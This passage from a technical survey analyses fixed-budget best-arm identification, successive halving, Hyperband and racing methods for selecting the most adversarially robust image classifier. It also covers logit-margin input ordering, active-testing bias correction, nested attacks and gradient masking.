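(The second row assumes the tester can find the extra 165 inputs.) Halving with stored results makes the same final comparison as exhaustive evaluation with half the computation. This works because only B is close to A. If several models were as close to A as B is, the cut after 250 inputs could easily remove A.

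*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to choose among versions of the instructions, tools and control flow that surround a language model. At each stage, the race runs every surviving version on the same new batch of tasks, then eliminates a fixed number with the lowest cumulative scores. The race found near-optimal versions with 60% fewer validation runs. The paper's theorem bounds regret instead of the probability of error. If every average at stage $r$ is within $\epsilon_r$ of its true value, the cut at that stage can lose at most $2\epsilon_r$, so the total regret is at most twice the sum of the $\epsilon_r$. A regret bound is often more useful for a robustness race, but like the test-set guarantees described earlier, this one covers only the finite pool of tasks.

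Both timetables require the tester to know the budget in advance, which is difficult when a shared GPU may become unavailable at any time. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes an anytime version of sequential halving. It repeats the shortest possible halving pass for as long as time allows and computes each candidate's average from all passes so far. With eight candidates, the shortest pass takes 24 evaluations, so the tester can stop at almost any time and have a reasonable answer. But candidates are then tested on different numbers of inputs, as they are under LUCB, so the tester should compare them only on the inputs they share.

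### Limits on every fixed-budget method

Could a cleverer timetable do much better? Audibert and colleagues prove a limit for 0/1 results. Suppose that all success rates lie between $p$ and $1-p$. Even a tester who knows every rate, but not which candidate has which, must for some assignment of rates to candidates make an error with probability at least

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(5+o(1))\,N}{p(1-p)\,H_2}\right),$$

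where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. The same $H_2$ appears here as in the upper bound, so it does measure how hard the problem is. The constants are far apart, though. With $p = 0.3$ and $N = 4{,}000$, and ignoring the vanishing term, this formula would permit an error of about five in a billion, so it doesn't exclude any performance that a tester might hope for.

The upper bound for successive rejects also contains $L$, which grows like $\log m$. For several years, many researchers expected that a better method would remove this factor, because fixed-confidence methods don't have to pay it. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved them wrong. For any method there is at least one problem on which the probability of error is at least of the order

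$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{N}{\log(m)\,H_1}\right),$$

apart from constants. Under fixed confidence, a method can keep testing until the scores separate, and so it adapts to the hardness of the problem. Under a fixed budget, it has to divide the evaluations without knowing the hardness, and the factor $\log m$ is the price of not knowing. Successive rejects is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to a constant.

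The worst case is a field with many candidates close to the best. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) points out that the proof uses only $m$ specially built problems, so the limit may not hold for a given field of models. The theorem's constants also make it irrelevant to small tests. For a problem as hard as the running example, it applies only to budgets above 100,000 evaluations.

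*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2016) shows that with two candidates and 0/1 results, testing both equally often is nearly optimal in most cases. This supports the way both timetables treat their last two survivors. The paper also shows that with two candidates, reaching the same small error takes fewer evaluations with a fixed budget than with fixed confidence. This is consistent with the previous result because the $\log m$ penalty arises only when the budget is divided among many candidates.

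### Results from 2026

Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* that fixing the budget makes the problem harder than fixing the confidence by at most logarithmic factors. Their proof converts any suitable fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. The new method divides the budget into equal stages and restarts the fixed-confidence method in each, allowing an extremely small error probability in the first stage and a larger one in each later stage. It returns the answer from the first run that finishes within its share of the budget.

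The construction is more useful for theory than for a small robustness test. With 4,000 evaluations and the recommended settings, it would run six stages of 666 evaluations, each enough to test eight candidates on 83 inputs. A Hoeffding race couldn't separate A from B in any stage, so the method would return an arbitrary candidate, whereas successive rejects would use the scores to choose one.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, shows that with three or more candidates, no method can match an imaginary, fully informed tester on every problem. This tester knows all the true scores and, before testing starts, chooses the share of the budget for each candidate that makes the error fall fastest. Several adaptive methods end up with the same shares, but for any method there is a problem on which its error falls more slowly than the tester's,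 by a factor of at least $1 + \tfrac{1}{8}\log m$. For eight candidates with normally distributed results, a sharper bound gives a factor of about 1.67, so a method could need 16,700 evaluations where the tester needs 10,000.

The proof starts from one problem and builds several variants of it, each with a different best candidate. A method must test two particular candidates heavily to recognise the first variant, and a different candidate heavily to recognise each of the others. No division of the budget works well for every variant, and there is no way to know in advance which variant applies. A team therefore has little reason to look for a perfect schedule and is better off choosing one that suits the mix of models it expects, such as a few strong models and many weak ones.

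*Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) studies how to find the best candidate among those that satisfy a constraint. A team faces an easy version of this problem when it wants the most robust model with at least 85% ordinary accuracy, because it can measure every candidate's ordinary accuracy before the race.

### Successive halving on a growing resource

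*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) uses the elimination schedule of sequential halving to choose training settings. Its method, now usually called successive halving, trains every model for a few iterations, measures its loss on validation data, drops the worse half and trains the others for longer. Despite the similar name, it differs from sequential halving, which tests finished models on more inputs each round. A robustness race could increase attack strength each round instead of training time.

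The statistics change completely. When a race tests finished models on random inputs, each result is an independent sample, and the average approaches the true score at a known rate. A half-trained model's loss is not a random sample of its final loss, and it may rise or fall on the way. Jamieson and Talwalkar therefore replace independent sampling with a convergence assumption: the loss $\ell_{i,t}$ of model $i$ after $t$ units of the resource approaches some final value $\nu_i$. There is then a function $\gamma(t)$ that never increases and tends to zero, with

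$$|\ell_{i,t} - \nu_i| \le \gamma(t) \quad\text{for every model } i \text{ and every } t.$$

Two models are certain to be in the right order once $\gamma(t)$ is less than half the difference between their final losses. If these are 0.20 and 0.30, for example, the comparison is safe when both losses are within 0.05 of their final values. Let $\gamma^{-1}(x)$ be the amount of resource after which every loss stays within $x$ of its final value, and number the models from best to worst. Successive halving is then certain to return the best one if the budget exceeds

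$$2\lceil\log_2 m\rceil\,\max_{i\ge 2}\; i\left(1+\gamma^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{\nu_i-\nu_1}{2}\Big)\right).$$

This has the same form as $H_2$, with $\gamma^{-1}$ in place of the inverse squared gap. The result contains no probability of error, but the user doesn't know $\gamma$, so can't tell whether the budget was large enough. Without a known rate of convergence, no method can rule out that a model it dropped would eventually have won. Jamieson and Talwalkar can guarantee only that the outcome is never much worse than that of dividing the resource equally. The regret is at most $2\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ times the value of $\gamma$ at the end of the first round.

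The proven advantage of elimination over equal division also depends on the number of models, $m$. In one of their examples, with evenly spaced final losses, the budgets for elimination and equal division are in a ratio of roughly $4m\log_2 m$ to $m^2$. That is about 2,800 to 10,000 for 100 models but 96 to 64 for eight, so equal division has the smaller proven budget until there are around 20 models.

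In their experiments, successive halving chose among 100 settings for a kernel classifier and reached the same low error more than ten times faster than either equal division or successive rejects. It needed about as many training iterations as successive rejects, but measured the validation loss far less often. For $m$ settings, they count about $m^2/2$ loss measurements for successive rejects and about $2m$ for successive halving, or 5,050 and 201 when $m = 100$. This advantage doesn't apply to a race on inputs, where the scores are already recorded and comparing them takes almost no time.

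### Hyperband

With a fixed budget, a user of successive halving must choose between training many models briefly before the first cut and training a few for longer. Starting with many is better if good models stand out early, but if their losses converge slowly, an early cut will drop some of the best. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids the choice by running successive halving several times, each with a different balance between the number of models and the initial training per model. These runs are called brackets.

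The user sets the most resource that any one model may receive, $R$, and the factor $\eta$ by which each cut reduces the field, usually 3. With $R = 81$ units, Hyperband runs five brackets:

| Bracket | Models in each round | Units each has received |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81, 27, 9, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 |
| 3 | 34, 11, 3, 1 | 3, 9, 27, 81 |
| 2 | 15, 5, 1 | 9, 27, 81 |
| 1 | 8, 2 | 27, 81 |
| 0 | 5 | 81 |

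Each bracket uses about the same total resource. Bracket 4 starts eliminating models after one unit of training each, while bracket 0 trains all five of its models fully. Hyperband returns the best model from any bracket. Running all five brackets takes about five times as much training as running only the best one, but the user doesn't have to know which one is best. On a range of deep-learning and kernel-based problems, Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods, which use earlier results to decide which settings to try next.

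A race that tests finished models on random inputs rarely needs this hedge. As Li and colleagues note, a random part of the validation set gives an unbiased estimate of the full score, so the tester can calculate in advance how reliable a cut after 50 or 250 inputs will be. Hedging makes sense when the user doesn't know how increasing the resource will affect the scores. Even then, the standard brackets are designed for users who can draw new models at will. A team with eight trained networks would have to leave some out of the smaller brackets, possibly including the best one. It would do better to start every bracket with all eight and vary only how much of the resource each receives before the first cut.

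## Testing the most vulnerable inputs first

Every race so far tests inputs in random order. A tester might finish sooner by starting with the inputs most likely to expose a weak model. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) tried this with formal verification in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, which seems to be the only published study that races models on robustness. They cut the running time 108-fold on one set of networks and 42-fold on another, and still selected the best network both times. However, the savings depended heavily on which networks they raced, and the same method could easily pick a poor model from a different set.

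### The simple race

The race has no statistical test. It counts how many proofs each network has and keeps only the leaders:

1. Run the verifier on the next input for every survivor.
2. Add 1 to a survivor's count if the verifier proves it robust. A counterexample, a misclassified input or a timeout adds nothing.
3. Keep the survivors that share the highest count and drop the others.
4. Repeat until the inputs run out. If several survivors remain, choose one at random.

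After step 3, all survivors have the same count, so a network drops out the first time it fails on an input that another survivor withstands, no matter how well it would have done on later inputs.

In the running example, A fails on 30% of inputs. If the eight candidates' results are independent, at least one rival nearly always withstands an input that A fails on, so the race drops A after the first input about 30% of the time. The race is usually down to one candidate within ten inputs, and that candidate is A only about a quarter of the time. The race is a little less likely to drop A if the candidates tend to fail on the same inputs. Under the paired results assumed for F-Race, each rival withstands an input that A fails on in 3% of all cases, so the chance of losing A on the first input is between 3% and 21%, depending on how much those inputs overlap across rivals.

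A larger test set doesn't make the simple race more accurate. Suppose only models A and B are in the race. On 5% of inputs only A succeeds, and on 3% only B does. The first such input decides the race, so A wins 62.5% of the time, whether the test set has 1,000 inputs or a million. Comparing the models' total successes after 1,000 inputs would pick A almost 99% of the time.

### Ordering inputs by the gap between outputs

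To make this race safer, König and colleagues reordered the inputs, aiming to test each network on its hardest ones first. They reasoned that a network proven robust on those is probably robust on the easier ones too.

They estimate difficulty from the network's outputs on the unaltered input. In this section, unlike earlier ones, Δ is the highest class score minus the second highest. If a network gives a photograph 6.1 for "deer" and 5.8 for "horse", Δ is 0.3, and a small perturbation might swap the two classes. If the scores are 9.0 and 2.0, Δ is 7.0, and the network's answer is probably harder to change. Computing Δ takes one pass through the network, a negligible amount of time compared with a verifier call that may last an hour.

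Each network has its own list of inputs, sorted from the smallest Δ to the largest. The first round tests each network on the input where its confidence is lowest, which may differ between networks.

König checked whether Δ is related to robustness by comparing its values, rescaled within each network, for inputs proven robust and inputs with a counterexample. Inputs with a counterexample tended to have smaller values on both datasets, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, found the difference significant at the 5% level. This is weak support for the ordering, because even a slight difference can be significant with around 3,000 results on each dataset. The test also treats results from the same network as independent, and it pools all the networks, so it can't show whether Δ sorts the inputs well for each one.

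### The experiment

The networks came from a public repository belonging to ERAN, another verification system, and varied widely in architecture and training. König and colleagues tested them on the first 100 images of each test set and allowed one hour per verifier call. They used VeriNet on CPUs for MNIST and α,β-CROWN on GPUs for CIFAR-10. Some calls ended without an answer.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
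|---|---|---|
| Networks | 31 | 27 |
| Networks with no proof on any input | 12 | 15 |
| Perturbation size | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Verifier calls, exhaustive evaluation | 3,100 | 2,700 |
| Hours, exhaustive evaluation | 1,380.93 | 558.44 |
| Hours, simple race with ordering | 12.83 | 13.18 |
| Saving in time | 108-fold | 42-fold |
| Regret of the ordered race | 0 | 0 |

The experiments compared the ordered race with three baselines: exhaustive evaluation, F-Race and the simple race without ordering. Each baseline was run on 200 random input orders. On MNIST, all the methods reached zero regret, and the ordered race used the least computation to do so. On CIFAR-10, the ordered race dropped candidates sooner than the others and quickly reached zero regret.

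König reports that the simple race without ordering always chose a suboptimal CIFAR-10 network. Taken literally, this means the best network lost in all 200 random orders, which would be surprising because it wins in any order that starts with the inputs it withstands. The published regret is an average over the 200 orders, so the statement may mean only that the average never reached zero. Either way, the simple race is unreliable on random inputs, as the running example suggests.

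F-Race dropped networks more slowly, so it needed more computation. König adds that it can end with a network that is worse than another by a margin too small for the test to detect. But F-Race ran only on random orders, so the comparison changes both the elimination rule and the input order. Adding the ordering to F-Race wouldn't be straightforward, because Cochran's Q and McNemar's test require every candidate to be tested on the same inputs.

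### Why time fell more than the number of calls

Elimination alone cannot produce the 108-fold saving. The race continues through all 100 rounds even when only one network is left. It must test all 31 MNIST networks in the first round and at least one in each of the other 99, for a total of at least 130 calls. Exhaustive evaluation takes 3,100 calls, so elimination can reduce the number by a factor of 24 at most.

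The true factor must have been lower still. König reports that some of the MNIST networks were robust on every input, and the race can't drop such a network. With two of them, the minimum rises to 229 calls and the largest possible saving falls to 13.5-fold. The rest of the 108-fold saving must have come from shorter calls. This is an inference from the published totals, which give these averages:

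| | Average call, exhaustive evaluation | Average call, ordered race |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.7 minutes | at most 3.4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.4 minutes | at most 6.3 minutes |

The scoring rule probably explains the difference. A timeout takes a full hour and adds nothing to a network's count, so networks that often time out tend to be eliminated early, and the race avoids their remaining slow calls. The winner has many completed proofs, which are often quick. The MNIST race took 12.83 hours, so it can have had at most 12 timeouts.

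A race on attack scores would show the opposite pattern, because attacks take longest on robust models. Suppose a race in the running example dropped every model except A after the first input and then tested A on the other 999. The number of evaluations would fall 7.9-fold, from 8,000 to 1,007. But A needs more passes per input than its rivals, so the number of passes would fall only 6.3-fold, by the estimate used earlier for AutoAttack. Savings like those on MNIST are therefore unlikely in a race that uses attacks.

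Stopping as soon as one network is left would save more computation. The team would then know which network won but not its certified accuracy, which it might want to report.

### How much the experiment proves

The MNIST result gives little evidence of whether the method finds the best model. A network that is robust on every input can't lose a simple race, whatever order the inputs are tested in, so zero regret was certain in advance. The race also doesn't separate fully robust networks from each other. A team with several such networks should race them again at a larger perturbation size.

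The CIFAR-10 race provided only one real test. Sorting by Δ always gives the same order, so repeating the race 200 times would have given the same result. Of the 27 networks, 15 had no proofs and were never serious candidates. Picking one of the other 12 at random would have found the best about one time in 12, assuming no tie for first place. One success is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show whether the ordered race works 95% of the time or 50%.

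Networks with no proofs also make the baseline look worse. They account for 1,200 of the 3,100 calls in the exhaustive MNIST evaluation and 1,500 of the 2,700 for CIFAR-10. Almost any elimination rule would avoid most of these calls, whether or not it ordered the inputs.

A much better test would take little extra computation. Both grids already contain the results of exhaustive evaluation, so anyone with those results could draw random subsets of networks and inputs and simulate thousands of ordered races, as Birattari and colleagues did for F-Race. This would show how often the ordering leads to a wrong choice, at least for networks like these. It would also allow a check on fresh inputs, which matters because 100 inputs leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points on each score.

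There has been little follow-up work. In the concluding chapter of the 2025 thesis, König still lists other architectures, other kinds of verification problem and architecture search as future work. In a related project, Bosman, Berger, Hoos, van Rijn and colleagues measured how large a perturbation each input can provably withstand, and studied how these sizes are distributed for each network. They tested whether the sizes follow a log-normal distribution, because a simple standard distribution could be estimated from a few inputs. For most of the adversarially trained networks, the sizes were not log-normally distributed.

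### When the ordering picks the wrong model

Suppose that in the running example Δ sorts every candidate's inputs perfectly, so that each candidate's failures all come first. A fails on its first 300 inputs, B on its first 320 and H on its first 700. No candidate is eliminated during the first 300 rounds, since all the counts are zero. In round 301, A withstands an input and the other seven fail, so the race ends after 2,408 evaluations. With a perfect ordering, the simple race always finds the candidate with the highest score on the test set. It doesn't need paired inputs, because it only compares how long each candidate's run of failures lasts.

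An imperfect ordering can make the weakest candidate win. Suppose that Δ orders the inputs perfectly for seven candidates but is useless for H, the weakest. H then withstands about 30% of its inputs from the start, and its first success typically comes within three or four rounds. A is still in its run of 300 failures at that point, so the race drops A and the other six, leaving H as the winner.

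This is an extreme case, but it shows a bias that König and colleagues don't discuss. When no candidate is robust on nearly all inputs, the ordered race favours models whose Δ-values predict robustness poorly. The bias didn't affect the fully robust MNIST networks because they had no failures to put first. On CIFAR-10, the race dropped networks early, so the winner must have been proven robust on some of its lowest-Δ inputs. With a perfect ordering, that would happen only if the winner was robust on nearly all 100 inputs.

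The best evidence on how good Δ is in practice comes from *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024), which calls Δ the "logit margin". The paper calls a model margin-consistent if its inputs have the same order by Δ as by distance to the nearest adversarial example. It proves that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size, some cut-off on Δ perfectly separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones.

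To measure how close real models come, they then attacked 32 robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, searching for the smallest successful perturbation. For 30 of the models, the Kendall rank correlation between Δ and the size of this perturbation was between 0.68 and 0.85. This correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the other two, both CIFAR-10 models, it was only 0.28 and 0.43.

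Even a fairly high correlation leaves many inputs in the wrong order. When Ngnawé and colleagues set each model's cut-off to catch 95% of the vulnerable inputs, it also wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones for the 30 better models, and about 83% for the two exceptions. A single early success can decide an ordered simple race, so the race could give the wrong result at any of these error rates.

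Relatively robust models can also be affected. The model with a correlation of 0.43 had 63.9% robust accuracy, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 models. Across all the models, Ngnawé and colleagues found no link between robust accuracy and the strength of the correlation.

A tester also cannot use one cut-off for all candidates. The cut-offs for CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.20 to 11.04, partly because networks differ in the scale of their outputs. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles Δ without changing any of its predictions. Sorting each network's inputs separately avoids this problem, but the tester then loses the paired comparison.

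For models with a weak correlation, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the distance from the model's internal features. With 5,000 training examples, this raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. But measuring each example's distance requires an attack, so in a race over 1,000 inputs the correction would take more computation than the race.

Two precautions make an ordering safer. First, the tester can run each candidate on all the unaltered inputs and record any it misclassifies as failures without attacking them. Otherwise, confidently wrong answers would appear late in the list because they have a large Δ. Second, the tester can attack every candidate on about 100 random inputs and check how well Δ predicts the results. If Δ predicts badly for even one serious candidate, a random order is better.

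### Choosing inputs on which the models disagree

An input that defeats every candidate doesn't help to rank them, so hard inputs are not always informative. In the running example, A and B should disagree on about 80 of the 1,000 inputs. If the tester knew which 80, testing both models on those alone would take 160 evaluations instead of 2,000 and give the same difference between their totals.

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, built a method called Model Selector around this idea. Their problem is to find the most accurate of many classifiers when a person has to label each test example. The method starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. It then repeats three steps:

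1. For each unlabelled example, work out how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which model is best.
2. Ask for the label of the most informative example.
3. Multiply the probability of each model that got it right by $1-e$, and of each model that got it wrong by $e$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The constant $e$ is an assumed error rate for the best model. With $e = 0.1$, one correct answer makes a model nine times as likely to be the best, relative to a model that got it wrong. Okanovic and colleagues found that such large updates put too much weight on a few labels, so a larger $e$ often works better. They choose $e$ before asking for any labels, using the models' most common prediction for each example as a provisional label. When the labels run out, the method returns the model with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples.

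Across 18 collections totaling more than 1,500 models, Model Selector needed up to 94.15% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model every time. On the ImageNet collection, it needed 74% fewer labels than random sampling and 69% fewer than ordering inputs by smallest margin, which is close to sorting by Δ. But to guarantee a model within one percentage point of the best, it needed 24% more labels than the best alternative on a dataset of drifting sensor readings and 12% more on a set of question pairs.

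*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with CODA, a method that also learns which classes each model tends to confuse. CODA beat five other methods on 18 of 26 tasks and often needed fewer than 25 labels to find the best model or one close to it. On two tasks with classes of very unequal size, it did much worse than random sampling, with 2.3 and 6.1 times the cumulative regret over the first 100 labels.

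These results concern ordinary accuracy and are hard to carry over to robustness for two reasons. First, when measuring accuracy, the tester has the models' predictions for every example before anyone labels it, and can use them to find where the models disagree. In a robustness race, the tester learns whether a model withstands an input only by attacking it, since two models can both classify an unaltered photograph correctly and still differ in how easily an attack can change their answers. Second, one label scores every model on an example and fills a whole column of the grid, whereas one attack fills a single cell.

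A tester who wants to choose inputs by disagreement therefore needs a forecast for each cell, which Δ could provide. After attacking a random pilot sample, the tester could estimate each candidate's chance of withstanding an attack on an input with a given Δ, then favour inputs on which the forecasts for the leading candidates differ. Nobody appears to have tested this method on robustness.

### Correcting the bias

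Any rule that favours some inputs distorts the scores. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021) that picking the examples where a model's predictions are least certain will probably overstate its error, because those examples are harder than average. The distortion can also differ between models and so affect their ranking.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 inputs have small Δ-values for A, and that A withstands attacks on 140 of these and on 560 of the other 600, so its robust accuracy is 0.70. If the tester is three times as likely to draw each small-Δ input as any other input, two thirds of the tests will be on small-Δ inputs, and A's average will be about 0.54.

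The remedy is to give over-represented inputs less weight. Kossen and colleagues use an estimator called LURE, which applies when the tester draws inputs at random with known probabilities and never draws one twice. Let $N$ be the number of inputs available, $M$ the number tested, and $q_m$ the probability with which the tester chose the $m$-th input from those still left. An equal draw would have given that input the probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. Its result gets the weight

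$$v_m = c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m} + (1 - c_m), \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

and the estimate is the average of the weighted results. If every remaining input is equally likely, $q_m = u_m$ and all the weights are 1. They are also 1 once the tester has used the whole test set, because there is then no selection left to correct. In the example, with few of the 1,000 inputs tested, small-Δ inputs get a weight of about 0.6 and the others about 1.8, which brings the expected score back to 0.70.

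Weighting can't correct König's ordering, because a fixed sort gives one input a probability of 1 at each step and all the others a probability of 0, and no weight can make up for inputs that had no chance of selection. For weighting to work, the tester has to draw inputs at random and give every input some chance of being drawn.

The variance also depends on whether the tester weights the failures or the successes. In the example, a single random test has a variance of 0.21. Weighting A's failures and subtracting the result from 1 lowers this to about 0.14, so the tester needs about a third fewer inputs. Weighting its successes raises the variance to 0.60, because most successes come from the large-Δ inputs, which have the largest weights. This difference follows from Kossen and colleagues' theory, in which the best probabilities for a quantity that is never negative, such as the error,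 are proportional to its size on each input. An ordering that favours vulnerable inputs therefore suits measuring failures.

Methods that score individual models accurately don't necessarily select the best one well. When Kay and colleagues used active testing to choose the best model, it had lower cumulative regret than random sampling over the first 100 labels on only 16 of the 26 tasks. They note that weighted estimates vary a lot early on, which is when a race makes most of its eliminations.

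A race works better when it measures the difference between two candidates directly. The best sampling probabilities are then proportional to the size of the difference on each input, which again favors testing where the models disagree. Suppose forecasts pick out 200 inputs that contain 64 of the 80 disagreements between A and B. It is then best to draw each of these inputs with four times the probability of any other. By the two-standard-error standard, the number of tests needed to separate A from B falls from 796 to about 508, a saving of 36%. Perfect knowledge of the disagreements would save far more.

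The betting race described earlier can use such weights if the tester draws inputs with replacement and multiplies each difference by $1/(Nq)$. The expected value of each weighted difference is then the true difference on the test set, whatever happened in earlier draws. The guarantee therefore holds for the test set as long as the stake times the largest weight stays below 1. The tester can reuse the stored result when it draws an input again.

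Δ can also help without changing the order at all. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine LURE with cheap predictions for every input in the test set. In a robustness race, the prediction $\tilde y_i$ could be 1 if Δ is above a cut-off chosen for that model and 0 otherwise. The tester then replaces each attack result $y_i$ with

$$y_i - \lambda\,(\tilde y_i - \bar y),$$

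where $\bar y$ is the average prediction over all the inputs and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to rely on the predictions. The correction averages zero over the test set, so bad predictions can't bias the score for any fixed $\lambda$. They can only make it less precise. Suppose that A's predictions are right on 90% of inputs, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance of a single random test falls from 0.21 to 0.10, and the tester needs about half as many inputs to measure A's robust accuracy.

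The same predictions are less useful for comparing two models, because pairing has already removed much of the variation they explain. Suppose the predictions for A and C are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Using $\lambda = 1$ would then raise the number of inputs needed to separate the two models from 130 to about 204, while $\lambda = 1/2$, which Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest as the cautious choice, would lower it to about 98. They also describe how to estimate $\lambda$ from the results as they come in. This introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of tests grows, so in a short race a fixed value of one half is simpler.

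## Starting with weak attacks and strengthening them for survivors

All the races so far run the same attack in every cell of the grid. A tester can instead start with a weak, fast attack on every candidate and run a stronger, slower one only on models that could still win. This matters more as models grow. Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), report that AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours on one V100 GPU for the top two CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench.

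### A score that can only fall

Suppose a tester has attacks of increasing strength, numbered 1 to $K$, and each one includes everything the previous one did. Such attacks are nested. Let $s_k(f)$ be the share of a fixed set of inputs that model $f$ withstands at strength $k$. A stronger attack can break more inputs but cannot repair one that a weaker attack has already broken, so

$$s_1(f) \ge s_2(f) \ge \dots \ge s_K(f) \ge \rho(f).$$

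This gives a safe rule for dropping models. If a challenger $g$ has a lower score under some weak attack $j$ than the leader $f$ has under the full attack, then

$$s_K(g) \le s_j(g) < s_K(f),$$

and the full attack cannot put $g$ ahead on those inputs. Successive halving on training time has no such rule, because a half-trained model's loss can still move in either direction.

A lower score under the weak attack is not enough to eliminate a model when the other model's score also comes from the weak attack. Even if $s_1(f)$ is higher than $s_1(g)$, the full attack may lower $f$'s score by much more than $g$'s. The leader therefore has to be evaluated under the full attack before its score can be used to eliminate other models.

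The rule covers only the inputs tested and the attacks used. To draw a conclusion about the population, the tester still needs one of the earlier elimination rules. The Hoeffding and betting rules keep their error guarantees when the tester runs the full attack on the leader and a weak one on a challenger. The mismatch favours the challenger, so it can delay an elimination but cannot make a wrong one more likely.

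A longer attack can fail on an input that a shorter one breaks. Many attacks shrink their step size on a schedule that depends on the planned length, so a 25-step run differs from the first 25 steps of a 100-step run. If the tester records every success and runs stronger attacks only on the inputs that a model still withstands, the model's score can't rise as the attacks get stronger. This also saves computation, because the tester never breaks the same input twice.

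### An example with three models

Suppose a tester runs a weak attack on three new models, X, Y and Z, with 1,000 inputs. The last column shows what the full attack would find:

| Model | Score under the weak attack | Score under the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.66 | at most 0.66 |

A race that keeps only the model that scores best under the weak attack selects Y, with a regret of 0.25. Keeping the best two would retain X here, but adding a second model like Y would eliminate it.

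Now suppose the tester runs the full attack on X before dropping any model. X falls to 0.70, which is still above Z's 0.66, so the tester can drop Z without another test. Y's 0.78 is above 0.70, so Y needs the full attack too. Y withstood the weak attack on 780 inputs, and it falls behind X once the full attack breaks 81 of them. The full attack can break 330 of the 780, so if the inputs come in random order, the tester should reach the 81st broken input after trying about 190. In total, the full attack runs on about 930 inputs (740 for X and 190 for Y) instead of 2,180.

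The tester doesn't need to guess that X is the right model to start with. A general procedure is:

1. Run the weakest attack on every candidate.
2. Take the candidate with the highest current score and run a stronger attack on a batch of the inputs it still withstands.
3. Repeat step 2 until the candidate with the highest score has faced the full attack on all its inputs. That candidate wins.

This procedure would begin with Y, switch to X when Y's score fell below 0.74, and finish after about the same number of full attacks. Apart from ties, it always selects the same model as exhaustive evaluation with the full attack.

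### Gradient masking

Models like Y usually score high because of gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) defines this as a failure to estimate a model's gradient correctly during an attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The attack's search makes no progress without a usable gradient.

Masking can arise by accident. In that study of classifiers for voting ballots, some trained networks gave one class a confidence of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic then made the gradient zero. The networks were still vulnerable to an attack with a modified loss function.

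Defences can also mask gradients by design. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that computed gradients through the compression step. But its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, and under attacks that replaced the compression step with a smoother approximation. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), stronger attacks defeated many early defences of this kind, and AutoAttack was a response to the resulting distrust of published scores.

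Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, provide real examples of Y. They attacked 35 CIFAR-10 models with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image and compared the scores with AutoAttack's. Four of the models, named after their training methods, were:

| Model | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ULAT (largest version) | 66.75% | 65.88% |
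| Interpolation | 66.72% | 36.45% |
| Fixing Data (largest version) | 65.10% | 64.25% |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 1.35% |

Interpolation ranks second of 35 models under PGD but 33rd under AutoAttack. PGD scores were much more accurate for most models, and 30 of the 35 lost at most three points under AutoAttack. Ranking by PGD scores would therefore work well for most of these models, but it would place Interpolation 0.03 points from the top.

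The safe rule would have found the most robust of the 35 models with only two runs of AutoAttack. ULAT's accuracy under AutoAttack, 65.88%, is higher than every other model's accuracy under PGD except Interpolation's, so only ULAT and Interpolation need the full attack. By the published counts, running AutoAttack on all 35 models took about 1,800 million forward and backward passes. Running PGD on all 35 and AutoAttack on those two would take at most 173 million, about a tenth as many.

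Some simple checks can reveal masking before a race begins. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests whether accuracy falls as the attack gets more steps or a larger perturbation size, and whether attacks with access to gradients beat black-box attacks. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a multi-step attack should beat a single-step one. A model that fails any of these checks needs a different attack, however high its score. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a model may resist every attack in the checks and still be vulnerable to another.

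### AutoAttack as a ready-made sequence

AutoAttack is already nested, because it stops working on an input after the first success. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?* (2025), describe its four attacks, in the order in which they run:

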